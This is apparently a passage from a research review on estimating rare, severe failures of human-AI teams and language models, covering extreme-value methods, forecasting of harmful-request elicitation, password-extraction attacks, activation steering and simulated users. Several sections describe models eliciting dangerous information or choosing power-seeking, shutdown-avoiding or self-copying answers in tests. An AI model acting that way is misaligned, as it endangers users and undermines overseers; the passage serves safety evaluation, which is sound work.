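| ξ | VaR at 99.9% | CVaR at 99.9% |
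|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (no loss can exceed 20) | 19 | 19 |
| 0 | 30 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 47 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 89 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 192 | 1,883 |
| 1 | 255 | infinite |

CVaR is infinite when ξ is 1 or more because the mean of the excesses is infinite. At ξ = 1, doubling a very large loss roughly halves the chance of exceeding it. Losses between 2,000 and 4,000 are then about half as common as losses between 1,000 and 2,000 but twice as large, so both ranges add about the same amount to the mean. Every later doubling adds about that amount again, so the total grows without limit. VaR remains finite because it depends only on how common the losses above it are.

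No real harm is infinite, so an estimate of ξ above 1 mostly means that the data don't limit how bad the tail could be. If the severity scale had a maximum of 100, the estimate of 220 would be impossible. The researcher would then need a model with a largest possible loss, and its estimates would depend heavily on losses near that maximum, which a small trial may not contain.

### What a few dozen large losses can show

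In a 1,000-case trial, about 50 decisions would exceed the threshold of 10. Half of these 50 would typically have a loss below 13.9 if ξ is 0.3, or below 14.3 if ξ is 0.6. About four would have a loss above 30 if ξ is 0.3, compared with six or seven if ξ is 0.6, so whether CVaR is estimated at 70 or 220 depends on about three cases.

The standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. Troop and colleagues use this result, and *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) confirms it. If ξ is 0.3 and k is 50, the standard error is 0.18, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. That range includes both 0.6 and zero, and if ξ were zero, CVaR would be only 35. Telling 0.3 from 0.6 reliably would take roughly 150 to 200 losses above the threshold, or 3,000 to 4,000 cases.

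The uncertainty in CVaR is just as large. A formula from Troop and colleagues gives the estimate of 70 a standard error of about 32, so the 95% interval runs from 7 to 133. CVaR cannot be below the threshold of 10, so even this interval is unreliable at this sample size.

Small samples can also bias the estimates. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reports that with 20 to 50 observations, the usual estimate of ξ is biased even when the model is exactly right. *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment* (2019) finds that both the bias and the variance of estimated quantiles grow as the tail gets heavier, so the method is least accurate for heavy-tailed teams, whose worst cases matter most.

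A lower threshold would provide more data, but the generalised Pareto formula is an approximation that gets worse as the threshold falls. With a threshold of 10, the researcher may have too few losses to estimate ξ. Lowering it to 2 may provide plenty, but most would be everyday mistakes whose pattern doesn't continue into the tail. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which uses such estimates to train programs to avoid large losses, describes the same trade-off.

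Troop and colleagues developed a correction for the bias that a low threshold causes. They tested it on simulated heavy-tailed data, using 5,000 to 50,000 observations to estimate CVaR at 99.8%. Apart from a few cases with 5,000 observations, the corrected estimate had a smaller typical error than either the uncorrected one or a direct average of the worst losses. In most cases, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. For one distribution, however, they did so only 73% of the time, even with 50,000 observations, because its tail resembles the generalised Pareto only at very extreme values.

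In the example with ξ at 0.3, extrapolation would take about 21,000 cases to bring the standard error of CVaR down to 10%, while directly averaging the worst 0.1% would take about 38,000. Even 21,000 cases is more than most trials of human-AI teams could collect, and the calculation assumes that the model is right. Extrapolation has a greater advantage at more extreme levels and for heavier tails. If ξ is 0.5 or more, the losses have infinite variance, so the usual standard error for the direct average doesn't exist.

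### From near misses to crashes

Road safety researchers have tested this kind of extrapolation more thoroughly than most. Crashes are rare, but cameras and sensors can record many near misses and measure how close each one came to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that researchers fit a statistical distribution to the closest near misses and extend it to the point of collision. They can then estimate a crash rate from data that contain no crashes.

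The estimates can be fairly accurate. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, used near-collisions from a 250,000-kilometre field test to estimate the frequency of rear-end collisions, and found the result reasonable compared with crash statistics. Orsini, Gecchele and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale road safety evaluation using extreme value theory*, compared their predictions for a toll road with six years of crash records. On about 90% of the road sections, the actual number of crashes fell within the prediction's 95% confidence interval. That is close to the expected 95%, although a wide interval can contain the actual number even when the prediction is imprecise.

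Near misses do not always resemble crashes, though. Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, examined data from ordinary driving in 100 cars. They found a severe discrepancy between crashes in which a car struck the vehicle ahead and near-crashes of the same type, so the events researchers had selected as near-crashes were a poor guide to those crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* gives a more positive assessment of near-crashes as a guide to events of moderate and high severity, but calls for more work on extreme crashes.

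The same doubt applies to medicine. A hospital could count how often its pharmacists catch dangerous prescriptions. But the dangerous ones they miss may be of a different kind, such as a normal-looking dose that is dangerous only because the patient has kidney disease. The hospital could then learn little about the missed errors by counting the caught ones.

### Forecasting a language model's riskiest query

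Near misses can be measured much more precisely in language models than on roads. A model's response to a query is partly random, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving information about a dangerous substance. A query that produces a safe answer on the first attempt may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Developers who test a model on 1,000 queries might see no failures, but they can still compare how likely each query was to produce one.

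Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the ten queries with the highest scores, they plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it to rarer queries. Extreme-value theory implies a straight line if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, so they call this the Gumbel-tail method.

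Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the straight line continues, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability of at least 10^(−2.67), or about one in 460, and one in 100,000 should have at least 10^(−1.78), or about one in 60. So a model that seemed safe in a test of 1,000 queries would have a realistic chance of failing on the riskiest of 100,000.

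To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used a small set of queries on each topic to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set on the same topic. When they used 900 queries to forecast the maximum for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were.

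They compared the Gumbel-tail method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The log-normal method underestimated the highest probability in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe when it isn't. The bell curve probably does badly because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to extreme ones.

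The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by about 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50. If 72% were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000. Most of the probabilities were very small, so a large ratio often meant a small absolute difference. But a developer expecting billions of queries would still care about the difference between one in a million and one in a thousand.

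The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then tested a model under these instructions with multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a developer most needs a forecast when no set of instructions in the test has pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the errors were closer, at 14 and 18 points.

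Most of the misuse forecasts concerned the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, which researchers can read directly from the model's calculations. Real failures can take many forms, and estimating their probability means sampling many responses to each query, although reweighted sampling might require less computation. In a smaller experiment of this kind, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest probability would exceed 50%. All the experiments drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and none forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. People who want to misuse a model will try new approaches when the old ones fail, so their later queries may be riskier than forecasts based on the earlier ones would suggest.

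### A kind of prompt that the test lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors in these forecasts come from. Part of the error is noise, because the top ten scores differ between test sets. With ten scores, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may be one reason Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. Another part comes from the curvature of the tail. The forecast will be too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

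The third part is the most worrying for anyone studying catastrophes. Suppose a rare kind of query is much riskier than all the others, and the test set contains none. The line then describes only the common queries, and the forecast can be far too low. This is the same problem as Team B's. Near misses are easy to measure here, but they come from the common queries and don't show how risky the rare kind is.

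Forecasts also seem to be too low for prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic that people had sent to a chatbot, and scored each by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which varied widely in size.

To solve this, they changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. In one experiment, a model had a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were far more effective attacks than the rest. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these,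 while a deployment set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords. Correcting the original model's forecasts by a formula, or training it only to keep the password secret, reduced the error less than sixfold. In a second experiment, where a program had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the new method reduced the error 14-fold. Training the program only to perform better did about as well, with a 15-fold reduction.

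A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained the password model without a safeguard and with a fixed division of the prompts, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest probability of revealing the password on new prompts rose from 11% to over 50%. They prevented this by blocking any adjustment that would make a prompt riskier, and the highest probability then fell greatly.

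Early attempts to train on the toxic prompts from real users ruined the models' replies. A gentler form of training reduced the squared error only about threefold and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The method also needs scores from a deployment-sized set of tasks during training, so someone must already have examples of the rare, dangerous kind. It can make a known kind of failure easier to forecast from small tests later, but it can't reveal a kind that nobody has collected.

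### Losses that begin at a threshold

Some systems may behave well up to a point and then fail suddenly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes modelling such failures with extreme-value theory. In the model, a quantity a, such as computing power or the intensity of an attack, fluctuates over time. The loss is zero while a is below a critical value c. Once a crosses c, the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be very large. Perrier argues that the chance of a catastrophic loss is then closely tied to the chance of crossing c, and that the losses can follow a generalised Pareto distribution.

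The argument is short and theoretical, with no data, and it combines two different situations. It first assumes that the loss is greatest just past the threshold, so almost any crossing is a catastrophe. But in its formula the loss grows with the distance past the threshold, so small crossings do little harm. A threshold therefore does not produce a heavy tail by itself, because the second situation also requires large fluctuations in a. If the loss is proportional to a − c, for example, and a follows a bell curve, very large losses will be extremely rare.

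The proposal is more useful as advice about what to measure. A person might check an AI agent's requests carefully at up to 40 an hour but approve everything at higher rates. Weeks of data from quiet periods would then contain no losses to extrapolate from. But a record of requests per hour would show how often the rate reached 35 or 38, and extreme-value theory could use that to estimate how often it would pass 40. This only works if someone already knows the threshold, which for people probably changes with experience and tiredness.

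### Would it work for people advised by AI?

No published trial of people making decisions with AI advice appears to have used extreme-value theory to estimate severe losses. The closest studies concern driving. In *Assessing a Connected Environment's Safety Impact During Mandatory Lane-Changing*, Ali, Haque and Zheng (2023) had 78 people change lanes in a simulator without driving aids, with aids that used information from other vehicles, and with the same aids when communication was delayed. Using block maxima, they estimated that the aids significantly reduced crash risk, but were less effective with the delay. Drivers using the aids still made the decisions, so the arrangement resembles a human-AI team, but there were no crash records to check the estimates against.

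Morando (2025), in *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, applied the method to a system that controls a car's speed for the driver. The estimated chance of a rear-end crash was extremely small with the system, but higher than with human control. Morando attributes the difference to the unusually cautious drivers on the test track. Similarly, if clinicians in a hospital trial took more care than usual because researchers were watching, the AI might look worse by comparison than it would on an ordinary day.

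Applying the method to other decisions would require losses that vary by degree. Most of the trials of wrong advice recorded only whether each answer was right, and a list of ones and zeros has no tail to fit. A scale with three or four levels is only slightly better. Some decisions do have losses that can be measured this way, such as the money lost through a bad approval or the size of an error in a drug dose. The 140 radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues gave a probability for each finding, so their errors also varied by degree, but the size of those errors doesn't measure harm, because a radiologist can be very confident and wrong about a harmless finding.

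A closer equivalent of the elicitation probability would be the share of clinicians who would accept a particular piece of wrong advice. Researchers can calculate a language model's probability to many decimal places, but to measure this share they have to recruit enough clinicians to observe some accepting the advice. If 50 clinicians review a case and none accepts the bad advice, the true share could still be as high as 6%. Jones and colleagues' method depends on distinguishing a probability of one in a million from one in a thousand, and both would look like zero in any affordable study of people.

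Data from people are also clustered. In the earlier example of 20 radiologists, 10,000 readings carried only about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. A threshold set at the worst 5% would leave 500 readings in the tail, equivalent to roughly 85 independent ones. If a few radiologists made most of the severe errors, that figure could be lower, and the fitted tail would describe those few people more than the team as a whole.

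People also change during a study. At the clinics in Nairobi, coaching nearly halved the share of visits that clinicians with the tool left in red, so an extrapolation from the early weeks would have been out of date a few months later. An update to the AI could have a similar effect overnight. Guo and colleagues' work on overlapping errors assumes that a person's ability to judge their own accuracy is constant, though they acknowledge that fatigue, learning and familiarity with the subject may change it.

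A hospital or company with many graded decisions could test the method on its own records before relying on it. For example, a bank whose staff approve payments with an AI's help could fit a tail to the losses from 2,000 decisions, forecast the largest loss in the next 50,000, and compare the forecast with what happened. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts similarly, on held-out queries. An accurate forecast would support using the method for losses somewhat larger than those in the records, but it would not rule out a kind of fraud new to both the staff and the AI.

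## Can test cases be chosen so that fewer are needed?

Researchers who test cases as they come spend nearly all their effort on decisions that go well. If they know roughly which cases are risky, they can test more of those and correct for the imbalance afterwards.

Suppose hard cases make up 1% of a hospital's practice, and a team makes a catastrophic error on 5% of them and on one in 10,000 of the rest. Its overall rate of catastrophic errors is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 6 in 10,000, and about five-sixths of these errors come from the hard cases. A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about ten hard ones and produce an average of 0.6 catastrophic errors. A test with 500 hard cases and 500 others would produce about 25.

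### Counting each case at its true weight

Those 25 catastrophes in 1,000 cases would be a wild overestimate if taken at face value. In *stratified testing*, researchers sort cases into groups beforehand, measure the failure rate in each group, and average the rates according to each group's share of real practice. *Importance sampling* does the same job by giving every test case a weight:

estimated mean loss = (1/n) × the sum of w(x) · L over the n test cases, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

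Here L is the loss on case x, p(x) is how often such a case occurs in practice, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. With an even split, a hard case has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and an easy one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The 25 failures on hard cases count as half a failure in 1,000, or 5 in 10,000. Strigini and colleagues' mammography model adjusts for the mix of easy and difficult cancers in the same way. The weights also work for CVaR. The researcher sorts the losses from worst to best and averages the worst ones, including cases until their weights, rather than their number, add up to the required share.

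The even split produces about 40 times as many failures as a random sample, but it makes the estimate more precise by a much smaller factor.

| Hard and easy cases in the test | Expected failures | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample (about 10 and 990) | 0.6 | 0.00077 |
| 500 and 500 | 25 | 0.00045 |
| 180 and 820 | 9 | 0.00038 |
| 900 and 100 | 45 | 0.00099 |

With the even split, about 95% of the remaining variance comes from the easy cases. The chance that none of the 500 easy cases fails is 95%. If none does, their true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three. Easy cases make up nearly all of the hospital's practice, so a rate that high would put the overall rate at more than ten times its true value. If one easy case fails, it adds 0.002 to the estimate, more than three times the true rate.

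In the last row of the table, researchers look for as many failures as possible. They find 45, but their estimate is worse than a random sample's. The best split, 180 and 820, follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Under this rule, the number of cases tested from each group is proportional to the group's share of practice multiplied by the standard deviation of its losses. Even with this split, getting the standard error down to 10% of the true rate would take about 41,000 cases, compared with 167,000 for a random sample. That is a useful reduction, but few hospitals could run a trial of either size.

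The number of test cases needed falls much further if the easy cases are known to be safe without testing. Suppose the AI had no influence over the easy cases and the hospital already knew that they never ended in catastrophe. All 1,000 test cases could then be hard ones, and the standard error would fall to 0.00007, compared with a true rate of 0.0005.

Stratified testing also gives a better estimate of how often the team fails on hard cases. With 500 hard cases, the researchers would know that the team fails on roughly 3% to 7% of them, while a random sample of 1,000 cases would probably contain no failure on a hard case. But to convert the failure rate on hard cases into an overall rate, they need to know how common hard cases are. If they assume a share of 1% and the true share is 2%, the overall rate is nearly twice their estimate, and the test results would not reveal the mistake.

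### Failures that the test never samples

Reweighting gives the right answer on average only if every kind of case that can fail in practice has some chance of appearing in the test. Suppose that one case in 1,000 comes from a portable scanner, that the team fails on half of these, and that the researchers took all their test images from a fixed scanner. The portable-scanner cases add 5 failures in 10,000, which nearly doubles the true failure rate. The estimate would stay at 6 in 10,000, with the same standard error as before, because the test would contain no portable-scanner cases to weight.

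Extrapolating from milder failures has the same weakness. With importance sampling, testers can at least take the simple precaution of reserving part of the test for cases chosen at random from practice. Every kind of case then has a chance of appearing, though a very rare kind may still not turn up.

### Directing the test towards the tail

Neyman's rule requires the standard deviation of the losses in each group, which researchers don't know before they test. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, propose using a small pilot to estimate what is needed. Their method is for AI systems that work in several steps, such as a language model that answers a question and then reviews its own answer. A tester can often restart such a system from any point, for example from a particular wrong answer held with 90% confidence, instead of waiting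 for a full run to reach it.

The pilot samples every starting point equally. The method uses the results to build a rough model of the whole process and calculate how much the uncertainty at each point affects the final CVaR. It then takes most of the remaining samples from the points with the most influence. In one constructed example with ten equally common points, only one could affect the worst tenth of runs. Knowing this in advance would reduce the estimate's squared error to a tenth of what it would be with equal sampling.

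A pilot can also give misleading results. When Bourigault and colleagues simulated ten points that all mattered equally, their method had more than four times the squared error of even sampling, because it used up samples on a pilot and then allocated the rest based on noise. When only one point mattered, its error was about a fifth that of even sampling. They also tested language models that reviewed their answers to 50 multiple-choice questions over up to six steps. At six steps, the method did worse than even sampling for two of the six models, apparently because the pilot missed rare bad outcomes and the method then took too few samples from the points that led to them.

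The remedy is to average the influence-based plan with one based on how often the system reaches each point. With this change, the squared error for all six models was below 10% of the error from even sampling. In a separate six-step test on questions about financial reports, the squared error was 29% to 64% of the error from complete runs at the same cost.

Focusing on the tail doesn't help when failures make up a smaller share of cases than the tail does. If fewer than 5% of cases have any loss, CVaR at 95% is the mean loss divided by 0.05, so the same plan is best for measuring both. This applies to Team B at 95%, since its errors make up only 4% of decisions, but not at 99%. On the original financial questions, where failures were often this rare, a plan based on the mean was clearly more accurate than the tail-based plan in 15 of 16 comparisons. On multiple-choice questions scored so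 that confident mistakes received the largest losses, the tail-based plan was clearly better in 23 of 24.

A hospital could similarly run a pilot on groups of cases, but the pilot would need to be large. If catastrophes occur in one of every 1,000 cases in a group, a sample of 50 cases from that group has a 95% chance of including no catastrophes. Neyman's rule would then allot the group too few cases, or none.

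### Making a language model fail more often

A tester can also change the system so that it fails more often and then calculate how often the original would have failed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show why this would be useful. They gave five language models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

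To avoid taking so many samples, they make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, a technique called activation steering. They sample from this version and weight each harmful response by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts and the real model gives it once in a million, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. They also mix some of the real model into the unsafe one so that anything the real model could write has a chance of appearing.

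The results matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. But Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples had produced no harmful response, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to judge which responses are harmful.

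Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the changes in wording still mattered a great deal. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 alternatives. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how the model will respond when someone words the same request differently.

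Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the model's own safety training to make it fail. Their example is a model trained to write secure code, which occasionally still writes an insecure comparison of two passwords or keys. They reverse the change that training made to the probability of each possible next word, and keep going past the original model until failures are common. They estimate how far to go with a scan that doesn't require anyone to check the code. They then check one batch of 1,024 programs and use the failures in it to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the model moves back towards its trained state. They extend that trend to estimate the trained model's failure rate.

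Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of samples. The method worked for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. It has so far been tested on one model writing short pieces of code.

A tester can also reweight the same batch in the ordinary way. For one programming task, the true failure rate was 1.2 in 10,000, but reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low. The amplified batch contained none of the failing programs that the trained model actually wrote, only failures of other kinds. The 95% interval was also far too low and quite narrow, so it gave no warning of the error. Extending the trend overestimated the rate by only 31%, though on another task its estimate was eight times too low. When the amplified batch contained nearly all the real kinds of failure, reweighting was usually the more accurate method. But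 a tester can find out whether the batch contains them only by collecting many real failures, which the method is meant to avoid.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out a broader three-stage framework for defining a rare event, estimating its probability and examining examples of it. They used it to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Their method cuts a story at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that makes hard-to-read stories more common than usual. They repeat this with stronger and weaker versions of the rule and combine all the samples, reweighting them to reflect the model's ordinary behaviour.

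This method generated about as much text as 4.2 million ordinary samples would, but reached events several orders of magnitude rarer. The estimates for the rarest events are rough. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by nearly their full value, and Dorman and colleagues describe them as probably right to an order of magnitude. The examples were still informative. The hardest stories to read often repeated one syllable dozens of times, which suggests a simple check that could catch them early.

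This approach works because readability varies by degree, so the method can move gradually towards less readable text. If the event of interest either happens or doesn't, such as a reply containing a fatal dose, somebody first has to find a graded measure that rises as the model gets closer to that event.

None of these experiments included a human decision-maker, and most of their techniques can't be applied to people. A tester can't restart a nurse from the middle of a decision, or create a more careless version of the nurse and calculate how much more likely each mistake has become. A tester can still choose the cases, but the choice can change how people behave.

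### Readers miss more when cancers are rare

Reweighting corrects for how often a case appears in the test, but it assumes that the team is as likely to fail on that case in the test as in practice. A program that handles each case separately meets this assumption, but people often don't.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how often radiologists miss cancers when cancer is rare and when it is common. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital's screening clinic, under invented names. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of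 the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

Suppose a researcher had run only the second test and reweighted the results to a clinic where 0.3% of women have cancer. Of 100,000 women, 300 would have cancer, and the researcher would predict that 36 of those cancers would be missed. At the miss rate found in the clinic, 90 would be missed.

The two settings also differed in other ways. In the clinic, for instance, the radiologists were doing their real job and may have been interrupted. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic, since it should have been higher there, where the patients appeared to be real. For predicting a team's performance in the clinic, though, the cause matters less than the fact that the enriched test predicted far too few misses.

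Laboratory experiments that control the setting find the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes one in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. They also tend to raise fewer false alarms, so a test enriched with targets can make a team seem to catch more targets and raise more false alarms than it would in practice.

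More reviewers may not help, because everyone's errors lean in the same direction when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed 51% of those cells, and the majority vote of seven people missed even more.

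### The effect on comparisons with AI

If enrichment changed performance equally with and without AI, a comparison between the two might still be valid. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* relies on this argument. Its researchers reweighted their results to the true share of cancers, but warned that extra vigilance may have raised the rate at which second readers corrected errors. They therefore consider the absolute rate unreliable but the differences between their randomised groups sound.

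Randomisation makes those differences valid for readers in an enriched test, but they may not be the same in a clinic. Kunar cites experiments in which a wrong prompt from computer-aided detection did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common. An enriched test would then understate the harm from wrong advice, which a study of worst cases is supposed to measure accurately.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives another reason for caution. In a set of mammograms with many more cancers than usual, AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%. But the study's radiologists, reading without AI, already caught many more cancers and raised many more false alarms than the original screening had, so the AI may have partly reversed a change that the test itself had caused. In the Swedish trial, which had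 an ordinary mix of women, sensitivity was higher with AI and specificity was the same, although that trial used a different procedure.

How often the AI makes mistakes also matters. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw wrong suggestions often, so they may have resisted them better than radiologists in a clinic would.

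### Hidden test cases in live work

Evans and colleagues suggest that their method of inserting known cases could become a routine audit. It would suit a human-AI team because the hospital knows the right answer in advance, the staff are working normally, and the AI can process the inserted case like any other. Without inserted cases, a hospital would need about 17,000 mammograms to encounter 50 cancers at a prevalence of 0.3%, and it might not learn for years which ones its radiologists missed.

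However, the number of hidden cases has to stay small. Inserting 50 cancers without raising the prevalence above 1% takes about 7,000 real mammograms. The estimated miss rate would still be imprecise, since 15 misses out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 44%. Inserting 1,000 cancers at the same rate would take about 140,000 real mammograms.

Airports use hidden test cases on a much larger scale. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those who fall below a set standard need more training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some projected images look artificial. If screeners can tell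 that these are fake, the test will overestimate how many real threats they find.

When test cases are frequent, their mix can also change how people treat the real ones. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images were test items with feedback, and the rest were real work, of which 20% showed cancerous cells. The share of test items showing cancerous cells was 20% for some participants and 50% for others. The 50% group missed fewer of the cancerous cells in their real work and raised more false alarms. Across all the images they saw, only 30% showed cancerous cells, compared with 20% for the other group, so the feedback may have been an important part of the effect.

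Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found something similar even when people knew about the test cases. In two small laboratory experiments, adding images with a target raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. Volunteers found more of the real targets but also gave more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from other shapes.

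A hospital that wants fewer misses might welcome this change. If it keeps inserting test cases permanently, at the same rate and with the same feedback, its measurements describe the care patients receive. But if it tests staff intensively for a month, publishes the miss rate and then stops testing, the published rate may not describe the care patients receive afterwards.

### Finding the AI's errors before involving people

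An AI can process a million stored cases while a clinician reads a few, so researchers could find the AI's errors first and then test people on those cases. The rate of joint failures is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that people accept.

Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error in one case in 1,000, and clinicians who see 200 of these errors accept 60 of them. The estimated rate of dangerous joint failures is 0.001 × 30%, or 3 in 10,000, with a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 3.6 in 10,000. Estimating the rate this precisely from naturally occurring joint failures would take around 290,000 decisions. Joint activity testing also selects cases on which the AI fails, but it is designed to show how a team copes with them and doesn't require an estimate of how often they occur.

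The calculation requires that the 200 errors be a fair sample of the dangerous errors the AI makes in practice. Invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Errors from a deliberately weakened model may be of the wrong kind, as Reichherzer and colleagues found with code. The researchers also need a reliable answer for every stored case, or their sample will leave out errors that no one has noticed. And the AI's output must not depend on the person using it, which rules out a chatbot that reads the clinician's opinion before answering.

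People must also accept errors at the same rate in the test as in practice, but they may be more vigilant when errors are common. If clinicians accept 30% of errors in a test where errors are common but would accept 60% where they are rare, the true rate of joint failures is twice the estimate. One compromise is to show each of 200 clinicians 99 correct outputs and then a single error. That takes 20,000 decisions, far fewer than 290,000, and no clinician will have become suspicious from seeing earlier errors. Another is to assign clinicians at random to different error rates, such as 2%, 5% and 20%, and measure whether, and by how much, the share of errors they accept rises as errors get rarer. Neither reproduces an error rate of one in 1,000.

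### Simulated users

Some researchers replace the person with a language model told to act like one. Angell and colleagues suggest this for extending their method to conversations, where the next harmful reply may depend on what a user says. A simulated user costs little and could make thousands of decisions at any error rate, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the model imitates a real user.

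Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested how well models imitate people's reliance on AI. In the original study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. When the AI sounded confident about college mathematics, people used its answer 90% of the time, while one model imitating them used it 5% of the time and another 95%. When the AI sounded unsure, people used its answer 15% of the time, but the model that had been closest to them on confident answers still used it 83% of the time.

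Even the best simulated user was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points across 15 combinations of subject and wording. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by an average of 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points, and that assuming no difference between subjects would give 4.6. They tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, some released in 2024, so newer ones may do better. Their comparison also covers only one kind of decision.

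Other evidence is mixed. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated and real users on mathematics tutoring and document writing. Ratings from the best simulators, which used profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles, had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings, which is high enough to help choose between AI assistants. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Tests with simulated customers underestimated AI agents' performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They also produced different kinds of failure than tests with people.

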